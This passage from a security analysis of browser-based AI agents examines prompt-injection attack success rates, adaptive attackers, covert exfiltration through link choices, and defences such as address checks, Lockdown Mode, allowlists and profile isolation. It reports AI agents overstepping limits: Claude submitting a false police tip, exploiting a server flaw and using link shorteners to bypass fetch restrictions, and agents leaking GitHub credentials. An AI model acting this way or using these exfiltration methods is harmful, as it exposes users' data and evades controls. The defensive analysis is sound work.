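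Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this case with others in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Fortune reports that in one of these, a model submitted forms on a government site instead of stopping before submission. The report also covers cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching pages. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases it has found as minimal. The cases come from tests and internal use, and Anthropic gives no rate for them, so they cannot show how often a customer's agent would do something similar.

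The police case shows that a network perimeter can lack the information needed to identify a harmful request. Even a proxy with rules on host, path and method would have received only a POST request to the address of the police form, with text in the usual fields. A real witness's tip would arrive in the same form. The two differ in whether the sender saw anything, which the request doesn't record.

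In the dinner errand, too, a deposit for twelve people goes to the same payment page whether it is for the right evening or the wrong one. A message goes to the same mail server whether it is addressed to the team or the whole company. Separating the good requests from the bad ones requires comparing them with what the employee asked for.

An operator could have the proxy refuse all POST requests. For a test on random web pages, that would have been a sensible precaution and would probably have prevented the tip, but it would also stop an agent from booking a table. Anthropic took a blunter measure and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. A company can do this temporarily for its tests, but not for a customer who needs the agent to book a restaurant.

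A proxy could also send the text of every form to another AI model to judge whether the submission looks false or harmful. This might well have caught a made-up witness statement. But because the check would depend on what the agent is doing and what it has written, with the destination as only one factor, it would be per-action authorization, even if it ran on the same machine as the network rules.

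The police case does not fit Hardy's description of a confused deputy. Claude did not use anyone else's authority, since anyone may send a tip, and no outsider chose what it wrote. A capability system would not have helped, because a public form accepts submissions from people who hold no capability. Premise 3 therefore doesn't depend on prompt injection. Even a model that never followed instructions from a hostile page could misjudge what its task allowed and submit a form it shouldn't have, and a site that takes forms from the public would accept it.

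### Should websites protect themselves?

One reply is that a website should not act on a request just because it is correctly formatted. Sites have dealt with fraud, spam and forged requests for decades, and cross-site request forgery declined because they changed their forms and cookies. The Philadelphia tip got only as far as a spam folder. A server also has information that a proxy lacks, such as the account's history and usual payment size. It can ask for the password again before changing a forwarding address, or send a code to the customer's phone before taking a large payment.

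These measures reduce the damage from a misled agent, and for banks and mail providers they may matter more than any network control. They work best when the extra step goes through something the agent cannot reach, so a code sent by email gives little protection if the agent has the mailbox open.

A site usually cannot distinguish the agent from its user. An agent that runs in the employee's own browser sends the same cookies from the same network address as the employee. Some sites look for signs of automation, such as unnaturally regular typing, and block what they find. This stops misled agents, but it also stops agents the site wants, such as one booking a restaurant table for twelve.

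Sites also have little reason to prevent some of the mistakes when the user bears the loss. If an agent pays a deposit to the wrong restaurant, the booking looks valid to the restaurant, and its owner may be glad to have it. By contrast, the police have a reason to filter out false tips, because they are the ones those tips would harm.

A large bank can redesign its payment page for agents, but the many less-visited sites that make allowlists impractical mostly belong to small businesses using forms that somebody else built. Roesner and Kohlbrenner raise a similar concern about ceLLMate, a proposed system that enforces rules each website supplies for agents. The system depends on web developers to write correct rules.

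Even a site with careful safeguards cannot check an agent's actions against what the user asked it to do. The mail server has no copy of the employee's request, so it cannot detect that a message to the whole company should have gone to twelve people. It could ask the account holder to confirm each large mailing, which would help here, but a restaurant whose booking form takes only a name and a phone number has no account holder to ask.

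## How often agents are misled by web pages

Unlike the website, the agent has the user's request. If it could always tell that request apart from text written by a stranger, most of the attacks described so far would fail at the first step. The agent would still make mistakes that involve no attacker, such as the false police tip, but many employers would tolerate those.

Employers already rely on their staff's judgment. Staff read strangers' web pages with company email open in another tab, and few companies restrict them to a list of approved sites. If models become as hard to fool as a sensible employee, the lack of a network perimeter matters much less. By mid-2026 there was good evidence for this view. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and Anthropic's Boris Cherny called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully"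 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### Training and detectors

Developers make agents more resistant to prompt injections mainly in two ways. Anthropic trains Claude on simulated web content containing these injections and rewards the model for recognizing and refusing them, including those that sound urgent or official. It also runs classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, on all the untrusted content the agent reads. The classifiers scan for commands in hidden text, altered images and deceptive buttons, and when they flag something, the system adjusts Claude's behavior.

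An allowlist enforces a fixed rule, but training and detection only make an injection less likely to succeed. Their effectiveness is therefore usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. That rate depends on both the agent and the attacks tested.

### Thirteen months of figures for Claude

Anthropic has published more of these rates for browsing than most developers, and they have fallen a long way.

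| Date | Agent | Test | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude for Chrome, preview | 123 test cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Claude for Chrome with Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026 | Claude in Chrome with Opus 4.8 | Combinations of known techniques | – | Under 0.08% |
| September 2026 | Claude Cowork with Fable 5.1 | 110 environments, 10 attempts each | 2.64% | 0% |

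The August 2025 test ran the agent in "autonomous mode", where it acts without human involvement. This was riskier than the setup Anthropic recommended, since the extension asked users before high-risk actions by default. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) still called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and could hardly imagine a case for releasing such an agent without completely reliable protection.

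For the November test, Anthropic built an automated attacker that tried and combined many techniques known to work. It ran the same attacker against four models, each with and without safeguards, so the results indicate how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the safeguards. Without safeguards, Opus 4.5 followed 8.0% of the attacks it encountered, compared with 13.8% for the older Sonnet 4. The original safeguards lowered the Opus 4.5 rate only to 7.6%, while the new ones lowered it to 1.4%.

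Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* gives an attack success rate of less than 0.08% for the extension with Opus 4.8. The test again combined techniques known to be effective, but Anthropic does not give the number of attempts. The safeguards probably account for much of the low rate, since Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 without them was somewhat less robust than its predecessor in several kinds of agent work, including resistance to injections.

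The 23.6% rate is for an unprotected agent facing one set of attacks, and the 0.08% rate is for a protected agent facing another, so the nearly 300-fold difference between them is not a reliable measure of improvement. Comparisons within a single test are safer and show smaller gains, such as the fall from 10.7% for Sonnet 4 with the old safeguards to 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with the new ones.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the September test in the most detail. Professional attackers developed the injections against an older model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic then placed them in 110 environments that it had kept out of training and arranged so that the agent always encountered the attack. A program checked whether each attack succeeded. Without safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and with Anthropic's strongest safeguards, none did.

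Those safeguards include a second classifier that can block the agent's actions, so the zero partly reflects per-action authorization. The test is also too small to establish a rate of zero. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.08% would have no failures in 1,100 independent attempts about 41% of the time.

Three weeks after the September figures, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, also reports progress in the cheaper Haiku 5.5.

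Other developers' models did much worse on a shared benchmark of 1,804 attacks from public competitions, run by the security company Gray Swan. Given 15 attempts, an attacker had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against the best model from another company (Gemini 3.7 Flash), and between 24% and 53% against most of the rest. Anthropic published this comparison, but Gray Swan ran it, and the Claude models ran without their injection-specific safeguards. Conclusions about premise 4 drawn from Claude's results do not apply to an agent built on a different model.

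### Attackers who adapt

A test with a fixed set of attacks gets easier for agents to pass over time because developers train against the attacks they know. Anthropic warns that such tests can give a false sense of security, and cites 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues on bypassing defences with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes the attack in response to what the agent does.

Even a modest change to the set of attacks can shift the measured rates. The Decoder's report on Opus 5 gave that model's rate on the Gray Swan benchmark as 2.0% after 15 attempts, and Fable 5's as 2.8%. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8% and 6.5% for the same two models. By then it had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports, though it had also changed some other details of the setup.

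Attack success rose much more when Gray Swan retrained Shade, its automated attacker, which uses search, reinforcement learning and human insight to improve its injections. Anthropic has used Shade on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The original version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5. The new version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%. Injection detectors lowered that to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

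Anthropic describes these conditions as highly permissive. The attacker practised on the same scenarios used in the test, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's setup and is more likely to be detected after repeated attempts. These are good reasons not to treat 90.93% as a forecast. But anyone can subscribe to a popular browser agent and practise attacking it on their own account. The vendor might notice, and the attacker wouldn't know the victim's exact task or open tabs, but they would still know much more than an attacker who has to guess.

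The results for Fable 5.1 are more encouraging. Anthropic passes some of its requests to the older Opus 4.8 when a filter for cybersecurity topics flags them. Every successful attack by the stronger version of Shade came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. However, the filter may have sent the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8. Customers also get the combined system, and the attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against it without injection detectors and 12.80% with them.

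Computer-use agents have also become better at resisting attacks. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026, a single attack on Opus 4.6 through a graphical desktop succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, it reported, the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In September, Shade succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 on a desktop. However, Gray Swan built its stronger attacker for coding, so the September desktop and browser results do not include an attacker of that kind.

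### Requests that look legitimate

Early injections were often blunt commands to ignore the user. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that the most effective ones now resemble social engineering, or deceiving someone into handing over information or access. OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It looked like a colleague's follow-up about a company restructuring. Among ordinary tasks, it asked the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system, and claimed the assistant was authorized to do so.

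In testing, the email worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might have information about a new employee process. That request helped the attacker by encouraging the assistant to follow up whatever the emails mentioned. OpenAI also says most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. The 50% rate is therefore for one strong attack under favourable conditions, and OpenAI does not say how often the same email would work today.

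OpenAI concludes that a filter on incoming text will usually miss a fully developed attack, because recognizing one is as hard as recognizing a lie, often without the necessary context. In the dinner errand, an honest restaurant might ask for the names and dietary requirements of everyone in a party larger than ten, and a thief collecting personal data could use exactly the same words. The agent also cannot ignore every instruction on the page, because it has to follow some to book a table.

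OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a human, but says that using one will not always be feasible or affordable. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has also conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration in which the security company LayerX tested six browser agents, including ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension. LayerX built a page that posed as a game that rewarded wrong answers. Once an agent had accepted that the usual rules did not apply, the game sent it to the user's work GitHub account to copy login credentials. All six agents sent the credentials to the attacker, and none flagged this as a violation of its rules.

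LayerX used a harmless file, chose the conditions itself and reported no success rate over repeated attempts. It also has a commercial interest in alarming results. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Anthropic tried to fix it but failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the other three companies did not reply. Anthropic has since released several models that are more resistant, so the same attack may no longer work on Claude.

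LayerX's demonstration is still compatible with the rate of less than 0.08% that Anthropic measured, because Anthropic tested techniques it already knew to be effective and LayerX used a new one. Anthropic's safety page warns that attacks may emerge that its evaluations did not cover.

### A thousand hostile pages

A low success rate per page also becomes a high risk over many pages. Suppose an agent has a 0.08% chance of following the injection on each hostile page it reads. The chance that it resists 1,000 such pages is 0.9992 to the power 1,000, or about 45%, which leaves a 55% chance that at least one attack succeeds. After about 3,700 hostile pages, that chance reaches 95%.

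One user may never meet 1,000 hostile pages, but a large company's agents could. If they read 100,000 pages a day and one in 10,000 is hostile (an invented figure), they will meet ten a day, or 1,000 in 100 days.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but the published results suggest they are not, because some attacks work repeatedly and most never work. In Gray Swan's tests, reported by The Decoder, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. Fable 5.1's 29 failures in the September browser test were also concentrated in 10 of the 110 environments. Independent failures would have been spread over about 26.

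Whether this clustering helps the defender depends on what the 1,000 pages contain. If each carries a different attack, drawn at random from the kind used in the test, the 55% chance of at least one success still holds. If all of them carry copies of one attack, that chance is lower, but a successful attack can work on many agents at once. In the extreme case, where an attack works either always or never, there is a 0.08% chance that all 1,000 copies succeed, and otherwise none do. The average number of successes is 0.8 in both cases, but a company would find one leak much easier to deal with than a thousand. Anthropic similarly notes that one email sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every agent that summarizes it.

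The other, more important assumption is that the test attacks are representative. Attackers can discard what fails and reuse what works, rather than choosing at random from a developer's test set. An attack that succeeds half the time, as OpenAI's email did, has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The 55% figure could instead be too high, because many attackers may be less skilled than the professionals who write these tests, and because 0.08% is an upper limit on the measured rate.

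### Using a low rate

A low attack success rate is a good reason to let an agent read unfamiliar pages when a successful injection would do little harm. If the agent only compares restaurants and has no access to private accounts, a hostile review might lead it to recommend a bad restaurant. That would waste an employee's evening, but it would seldom happen at a rate of less than 0.08% per hostile page. Having a person approve each page would be excessive.

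The same rate is a poor reason to give the agent access to a mailbox containing the finance department's messages. The possible loss is far larger, and an attacker who knows this has more reason to develop an attack that works. Anthropic reports a low rate for its own extension, but its advice reflects this difference and warns against three things the dinner errand involves. Anthropic tells users to avoid unfamiliar sites and sites with content from unknown users, and strongly advises against using the extension with work accounts that hold sensitive company data.

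A company that trusts its staff to recognize most frauds still limits what one deceived employee can do. OpenAI gives the example of a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The company expects some customers to lie, so its software caps refunds even when the worker believes the customer. OpenAI recommends putting the same controls on an agent as on a person in the same job, to limit the damage when a deception succeeds.

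## Narrower network rules: exact addresses, stored pages and closed task lists

Network rules can provide some of those controls, as long as they do not depend on whether a site is trustworthy. An address that was public before a conversation began is unlikely to contain anything the user said in that conversation, no matter who owns the site. OpenAI built its current link check for ChatGPT on this idea.

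### Checking the exact address

OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that finds public web pages the way a search engine does and records their addresses. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data. When ChatGPT is about to load a page or image on its own, the system checks whether the exact address is in the crawler's records. If it is, ChatGPT loads it. Otherwise, the system either directs ChatGPT to try another website or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation, then lets the user decide whether to open it.

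The crawler has to be independent of users' chats. Otherwise one chat could add an address containing someone's private data to the records, and that address would count as public in the next chat.

Suppose the hostile review in the dinner errand contains an instruction to append a message from the finance department to a web address and open it. The crawler has not found that address before, so the check blocks the automatic request even if the model follows the instruction. This holds whether the address is on the attacker's server or a respected platform. An obscure restaurant's page still loads normally if the crawler has found it, so the check works much better for rarely visited sites than a list of trusted domains does.

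OpenAI says the check is meant only to stop the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. It says the check does not ensure that a page's content is trustworthy, that the page won't try to manipulate the user, or that it contains no harmful instructions. A prompt injection can therefore still distort ChatGPT's answer. Google applies a similar restriction in Chrome to addresses that the agent's model generates.

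The check also helps only where developers use it. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, OpenAI added an earlier link check to ChatGPT in December 2023 but left it out of the macOS and iOS apps.

### Forms and signed-in pages

Checking the address protects against leaks when an agent reads a public page, because the request contains little else. But when an agent submits a form, the browser usually sends the contents in the body of the request, separately from the address. A restaurant's booking form has a public address, so it would pass the check whatever the agent had typed. Scripts on a live page can also read what the agent types and send it elsewhere before the agent clicks anything.

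Some forms, especially search forms, put their contents in the address. The check may then block a harmless search, such as one for a table for twelve next Thursday, because no crawler has seen the resulting address. The same check could allow a booking form full of stolen data if the form's contents are not in the address.

Signing in causes similar problems. The browser sends the username and password in the body of a form, not in the address, so a fake sign-in page would pass the check if the crawler had recorded it. After sign-in, many addresses exist for only one user, so an agent limited to public addresses could not open, for example, the mail thread with the team's dietary requirements. Exempting the mail site would let the agent work but remove the check's protection there.

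### Where an address came from

Anthropic's web_fetch tool lets Claude read web pages but not click or type on them. It checks where an address came from, not whether the address is public. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) explains that in the ordinary Claude chat product, the tool could open only exact addresses that the user had entered or Claude's search tool had returned. If Claude followed a hostile page's instruction to add the user's recent answers to an address and open it, the software blocked the request because neither the user nor the search tool had supplied that address.

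But the rule also let the tool open links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026, Ayush Paul reported that a hostile site could exploit this by offering a set of links and persuading Claude to choose among them based on what it knew about the user. Those choices revealed the user's name, home city and employer to the site, even though Claude never had to write an address itself.

Anthropic paid no bounty for the report, saying it had already found the problem internally. It has since stopped web_fetch from following links on the pages it fetches, which makes the tool less useful. If a restaurant's home page links to its menu, Claude can read the menu only if the search tool returns the menu page or the user supplies its address.

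Developers who build their own products on Claude get a looser rule. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, the Chinese edition of the developer documentation, their web_fetch tool still accepts links from fetched pages by default, but they can turn this off. It also accepts addresses returned by the developer's own tools. If one of those tools runs code that Claude wrote, its output can include an address that Claude made up, so the documentation explains how to exclude such a tool. web_fetch also refuses any address that appears to contain a password or key, unless it also appears in the user's message or the developer's instructions.

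An older English edition of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* warns that some risk of leaks remains. It suggests that concerned developers disable the tool, limit the number of fetches or restrict the tool to known safe domains.

### How much a choice of link reveals

Paul's attack worked because a choice among permitted links can carry information. If a page has 26 links, one for each letter, the site's server can record which one the agent opens. Each choice conveys up to log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

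In *The Read-Only Lie*, the blogger dyb counts 27 links on each of Paul's pages, one for each letter and one for a hyphen. The blogger estimates that the attack took about 30 fetches and could carry about 143 bits, and classifies it as a covert channel, a term from a 1973 paper by the computer scientist Butler Lampson for a path that nobody designed to carry information.

Short secrets take very few choices. The table gives the number needed to send a random six-digit security code, which contains about 19.9 bits.

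| Permitted links to choose from | Most bits per choice | Choices needed for the code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 20 |
| 26 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 2 |

A limit of five fetches would therefore not protect the code. A single choice between two links could reveal a smaller secret, such as whether the user's mailbox contains messages from a divorce lawyer.

Restricting addresses is still worthwhile because it makes large thefts much harder. If an attacker could have the agent fill 200 characters of an address, each chosen from 64 symbols, one request would carry 1,200 bits, about 250 times as much as a choice among 26 links. An email of 2,000 letters would fit into about ten such requests. Sending it one letter at a time through links would take about 2,000 requests, which is slow and easy to notice.

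OpenAI's exact-address check has the same weakness. Embrace The Red described the one-address-per-letter method in 2023 and considers it still viable. OpenAI's technical paper on the check also discusses it. The attack takes more work than Paul's did, because every address must already be in OpenAI's records, while Paul's site could generate new links as Claude went along.

An earlier ChatGPT rule failed for a similar reason. It stopped ChatGPT from adding data to an address, but researchers at the security company Radware got around it with a set of ready-made addresses. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* reports that OpenAI learned of the problem in September 2025 and patched it in mid-December.

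Embrace The Red suggests either blocking an agent's repeat requests to the same address within a session or reusing the first copy of the page for a few minutes. Either measure would make a fixed alphabet of addresses much less useful, since most names and codes repeat a character. Neither would have stopped Paul's attack, in which each choice led to new addresses.

A monitor could look for suspicious runs of requests to one site, as dyb proposes, but an agent reading a long manual page by page can produce a similar pattern. The post also considers a gateway that removes every part of an address that the agent can choose. That would close this channel, but the agent could no longer browse any site with more than one page.

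### Stored pages

An attacker can tell which link the agent chose only if the agent's request reaches the attacker's server. If the agent reads a copy of the page that its provider has already stored, that server receives no request.

OpenAI uses stored pages in Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that it launched for organizations in February 2026 and began extending to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that browsing in this mode uses only cached content, so no live request leaves the network that OpenAI controls. OpenAI turns features off entirely where it cannot give strong guarantees that data will stay safe.

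OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a ChatGPT setting that disables agent mode, which operates websites, and deep research, which compiles long reports from many sources. With the setting on, ChatGPT also can't retrieve images from the web, download files for analysis or let code written in its Canvas editor use the network. Search results may be limited, out of date or missing.

In the dinner errand, ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode could read a stored copy of a restaurant's menu, but it could not check whether the restaurant has a table on Thursday, book one or pay the deposit. OpenAI sells browser agents, and this setting enforces strict network limits by switching the browser agent off. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful. OpenAI says most users do not need the setting, which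 it designed for people such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations.

OpenAI says only that Lockdown Mode substantially reduces the risk of data theft through prompt injection. Data may still leave through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features, or newly discovered techniques. A hostile instruction in a stored page or uploaded file can also still make an answer wrong.

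Connected apps are probably the largest remaining opening for companies, because Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable them in managed workspaces, where an administrator chooses which apps and actions to permit. OpenAI advises against permitting any action in an untrusted app, or letting ChatGPT write to a trusted one unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker won't see the result. Under that advice, adding a row to a spreadsheet that only the finance team can open may be acceptable, but posting a comment on a document shared with outsiders is not. Who can see the result is a better test than the app's reputation, since most of the leaks through permitted sites used reputable services.

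People with personal accounts can turn Lockdown Mode off for one chat, so they can keep it on while discussing a confidential contract and turn it off to book a dinner. But the mode does not change ChatGPT's memory feature, so any details it saves from the locked chat may be available in the unlocked one.

### Closed lists for fixed tasks

Stored pages are no use to an agent that has to submit forms. But if the agent does the same job every day, the employer may be able to list the sites it needs. An agent that files expense claims, for example, might need only the company's expense system and a page of exchange rates.

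HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* reproduces a guide by AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, to setting up such a list. The agent's browser runs on a private network behind a firewall that works much like the proxies for coding agents. The firewall reads the host's name from the Server Name Indication (SNI) field, which the browser sends unencrypted at the start of an encrypted connection. It also records the connections it blocks.

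According to the guide, customers in regulated industries regularly ask for this kind of control during security reviews. Companies that provide software to many clients want it too, because one client may need a site that another blocks. The list applies regardless of any instructions to the agent on a hostile page, and auditors can use the firewall's log as evidence of what it blocked.

The log is also more informative when the task is fixed. If an expenses agent needs only two sites, an attempt to open a third deserves investigation. An agent that has to search for what it needs will run into blocks during normal work, so each block is weaker evidence that something is wrong.

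The list must also include the other hosts that each page loads files from. The guide says that AWS's documentation site loads files from cloudfront.net, and recommends adding such domains if pages don't display properly. But CloudFront delivers content for any AWS customer, so permitting the whole domain also permits pages controlled by other customers. An administrator can avoid this by listing only the CloudFront host that the page uses and updating the entry if the host changes.

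The guide's sample list has a similar problem because it includes amazonaws.com, a broad entry that was also on the list Davidovich and colleagues used. AWS acknowledges the problem and recommends private connections to its services instead.

The firewall also relies on the host name that the connection supplies, so traffic with a forged name could get through. AWS warns that an agent might look up a blocked site's numeric address and connect to it directly. An ordinary browser takes the host name from the URL it is opening, so a web page has little chance to forge it. The risk is greater when the agent can also run its own code. AWS suggests adding a filter on address lookups, which can also stop data from leaving through the lookups. Unless the firewall decrypts traffic, it cannot inspect what the agent sends to a permitted site.

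Administrators can also enforce the list inside the browser. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Control where your AI agents can browse with Chrome enterprise policies* (2026) describes an AWS service that does this with the same policies companies use to manage Chrome on employees' computers. It lists visits to unauthorized sites, saved passwords and unapproved downloads as risks these policies address.

agent-browser's *Security*, the documentation for a command-line tool that lets agents control a browser, sets out the limits of a list enforced at this level. The tool blocks pages on unlisted domains and anything that a permitted page tries to load from them. Its block on some kinds of live connection is only a best effort, because under certain settings a page's scripts could undo it. The documentation therefore recommends a network or operating-system rule as well.

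The tool also won't combine a list with an existing browser profile, because pages from the earlier session might run before the restrictions take effect. The agent therefore starts logged out and has to sign in again, which it can do with stored passwords that the model never sees.

A domain allowlist can also permit sites the administrator didn't intend. In the domain filter for Anthropic's web_fetch, an entry for example.com covers all its subdomains. Anthropic warns about look-alike names too, such as one that replaces a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter of the same shape. An administrator who pastes such a name into the list would permit the wrong site without noticing.

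A list may also cover only some of the agent's traffic. According to Anthropic's *web tools* documentation, the host list for Claude Cowork governs pages fetched from the user's side. It doesn't affect searches that run on the model provider's servers, because those travel with the ordinary traffic to the model. AWS offers a separate control for its own search tool. *Web Search in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds domain and published date filtering* (2026) says administrators can list up to 100 domains from which agents may receive results.

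Keeping these lists current also takes constant manual work and still leaves gaps, according to AWS's *Simplifying policy management with URL and Domain Category filtering*, which offers ready-made categories of sites as a remedy. For agents, however, AWS recommends allowing only the specific destinations they need rather than broad categories. The stricter advice is better for a fixed task, where the list is short and changes slowly.

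A list of allowed addresses stops being practical when the task grows to include the open web. An agent that files expense claims can work from a fixed list, but if it also has to collect missing receipts from hotels' websites, the administrator must add each hotel where an employee stays, and next month's hotels will be different.

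## Separate browser profiles, remote browsers and virtual machines

The hotel websites an agent visits next month are less of a worry if the agent holds nothing worth stealing. Isolation of state limits what an agent holds instead of where it can go. State means anything that gives the agent information or access, such as cookies, saved passwords, files, open programs and a connection to a private network.

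Isolation does not make an agent less likely to follow a prompt injection, but it reduces what an attacker gains when the agent does.

There are four main arrangements:

- A signed-out session runs on the user's computer without the cookies that sign the user in to websites.
- A dedicated profile has its own cookies, history, saved passwords and extensions, and the agent can have its own accounts there.
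- A remote browser runs on the provider's servers and keeps its own state there.
- A virtual machine is a complete simulated computer with its own operating system. A separate desktop account is a lighter version, in which the agent gets its own user account on the person's real computer.

The table lists what the agent can reach under each arrangement before the user signs it in to anything or shares any files. The top row is for comparison.

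| Arrangement | User's logins | User's saved passwords | User's files | Home or office network | User's other programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension in the everyday browser | Yes | Often, by autofill | Varies | Yes | Varies |
| Signed-out session | No | Varies | Varies | Yes | Varies |
| Dedicated profile | No | No | Varies | Yes | Varies |
| Remote browser | No | No | No | No | No |
| Separate desktop account | No | No | Shared folders | Yes | Those installed for all users |
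| Virtual machine | No | No | No | Depends on its settings | No |

"Varies" appears so often because a browser session or profile separates only browser data. Whether the agent can also open files or start programs depends on the application that runs it.

### Signed-out sessions

OpenAI offered a signed-out mode in Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the agent in this mode used no existing cookies and was not logged in to any account unless the user specifically approved it. OpenAI presented the mode as a way to reduce the risk that an attacker would reach the user's data or act as the user. Whether signed in or signed out, the agent could not download files, install extensions or open other programs on the computer.

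The mode would also have weakened the theft that Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated on Atlas, because an attacker gains little from it without the user's cookies. Atlas has since closed. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, reported that it would close on 9 August and that its agentic browsing would move to the ChatGPT desktop app. But any browser with no signed-in accounts gives much the same protection.

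A signed-out agent can still reach the local network. Some office systems let in anyone on the company's network without a password, so a browser on an employee's computer can open them even without cookies. The agent also has whatever the user typed into the chat and any saved memories the product gives it. It can still submit public forms, as Claude did when it sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

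In the dinner errand, a signed-out agent can search for restaurants, read reviews and compare menus. It can't open the mail thread with the dietary requirements, but the employee can paste those into the request. A hostile review could then make the agent leak the requirements and perhaps the employee's name and phone number, but nothing else from the mailbox. The agent can complete the booking if the form takes only a name and number, but not if the restaurant requires an account, a deposit or a click on a link in a confirmation email.

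### Dedicated profiles

The ChatGPT desktop app has a built-in browser that works like a dedicated profile. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* says the browser keeps its own state and does not use the user's Chrome profile. The user can sign in to websites there, save passwords and add extensions. OpenAI suggests this browser for public pages, testing websites under development and tasks the user wants to keep inside the app.

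How much a separate profile isolates the agent depends on which accounts the employee signs in to there. If the employee signs in to company mail, the agent can access the same mailbox as it could in the everyday browser.

An email account is especially risky to share with an agent. Many sites let anyone who can read a user's email reset the user's password, so one email login can open many other accounts. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's help page for a product it has since withdrawn, gives an example very close to the dinner errand, in which a malicious comment directs the agent to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to the attacker.

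A dedicated profile is safer if the agent has its own accounts. The employee could forward the one relevant thread to the agent's mail address and have the restaurant send its confirmation there. If the deposit is €20 a head for twelve people, a prepaid card holding €240 covers it and caps the loss at that amount. With its own mailbox, card and booking account, the agent can finish the errand. It could still book the wrong evening, and an attacker could still steal the forwarded thread or the deposit.

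The drawback is that somebody has to create these accounts, load the card and forward the right messages, which may take longer than booking the table. The effort makes more sense for an agent that books dinners every week. The approach also fails when the task is tied to an existing account, as when changing a reservation the employee made last month.

A separate profile also gives little protection if an attacker breaks out of the browser. Many agentic browsers run on versions of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security patches. Trail of Bits warns that an attacker could combine a prompt injection with an unpatched flaw to take full control of the browser. If the attacker can then run programs on the computer, they can reach the user's everyday profile, which is a folder on the same disk.

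### Agents in the everyday browser

Many people use an agent as an extension in their everyday browser because it needs none of this setup. In *Codex Chrome extension*, OpenAI recommends the extension for sites where the user is already signed in, such as Gmail or Salesforce, and the in-app browser for public pages. Chrome may ask the user to grant the extension permissions that include reading and changing all data on all websites, and reading the browsing history from all the user's signed-in devices. Codex itself asks before using each new website by default, and it asks every time before using the browsing history, with no option to allow this permanently.

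The security company Zenity Labs analyzed Anthropic's browser extension in *Claude in Chrome*, after the extension's wider release in December 2025. The company objected that the agent is always logged in and that the user can't change this. The extension could also list the web requests a tab had made, whose addresses sometimes contain login tokens.

An agent that runs as a Chrome extension shares the user's logins by default, but it doesn't have to. Chrome installs extensions separately in each profile, so a user can install the agent's extension in a new profile, where it will be logged in only to the accounts the user adds. Few users will do this unless the product prompts them to.

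An agent in the everyday profile also shares that profile with every other extension the user has installed. In September 2026, the company Forever Security disclosed BragJack, a way for one malicious extension to hijack the AI features of Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome.

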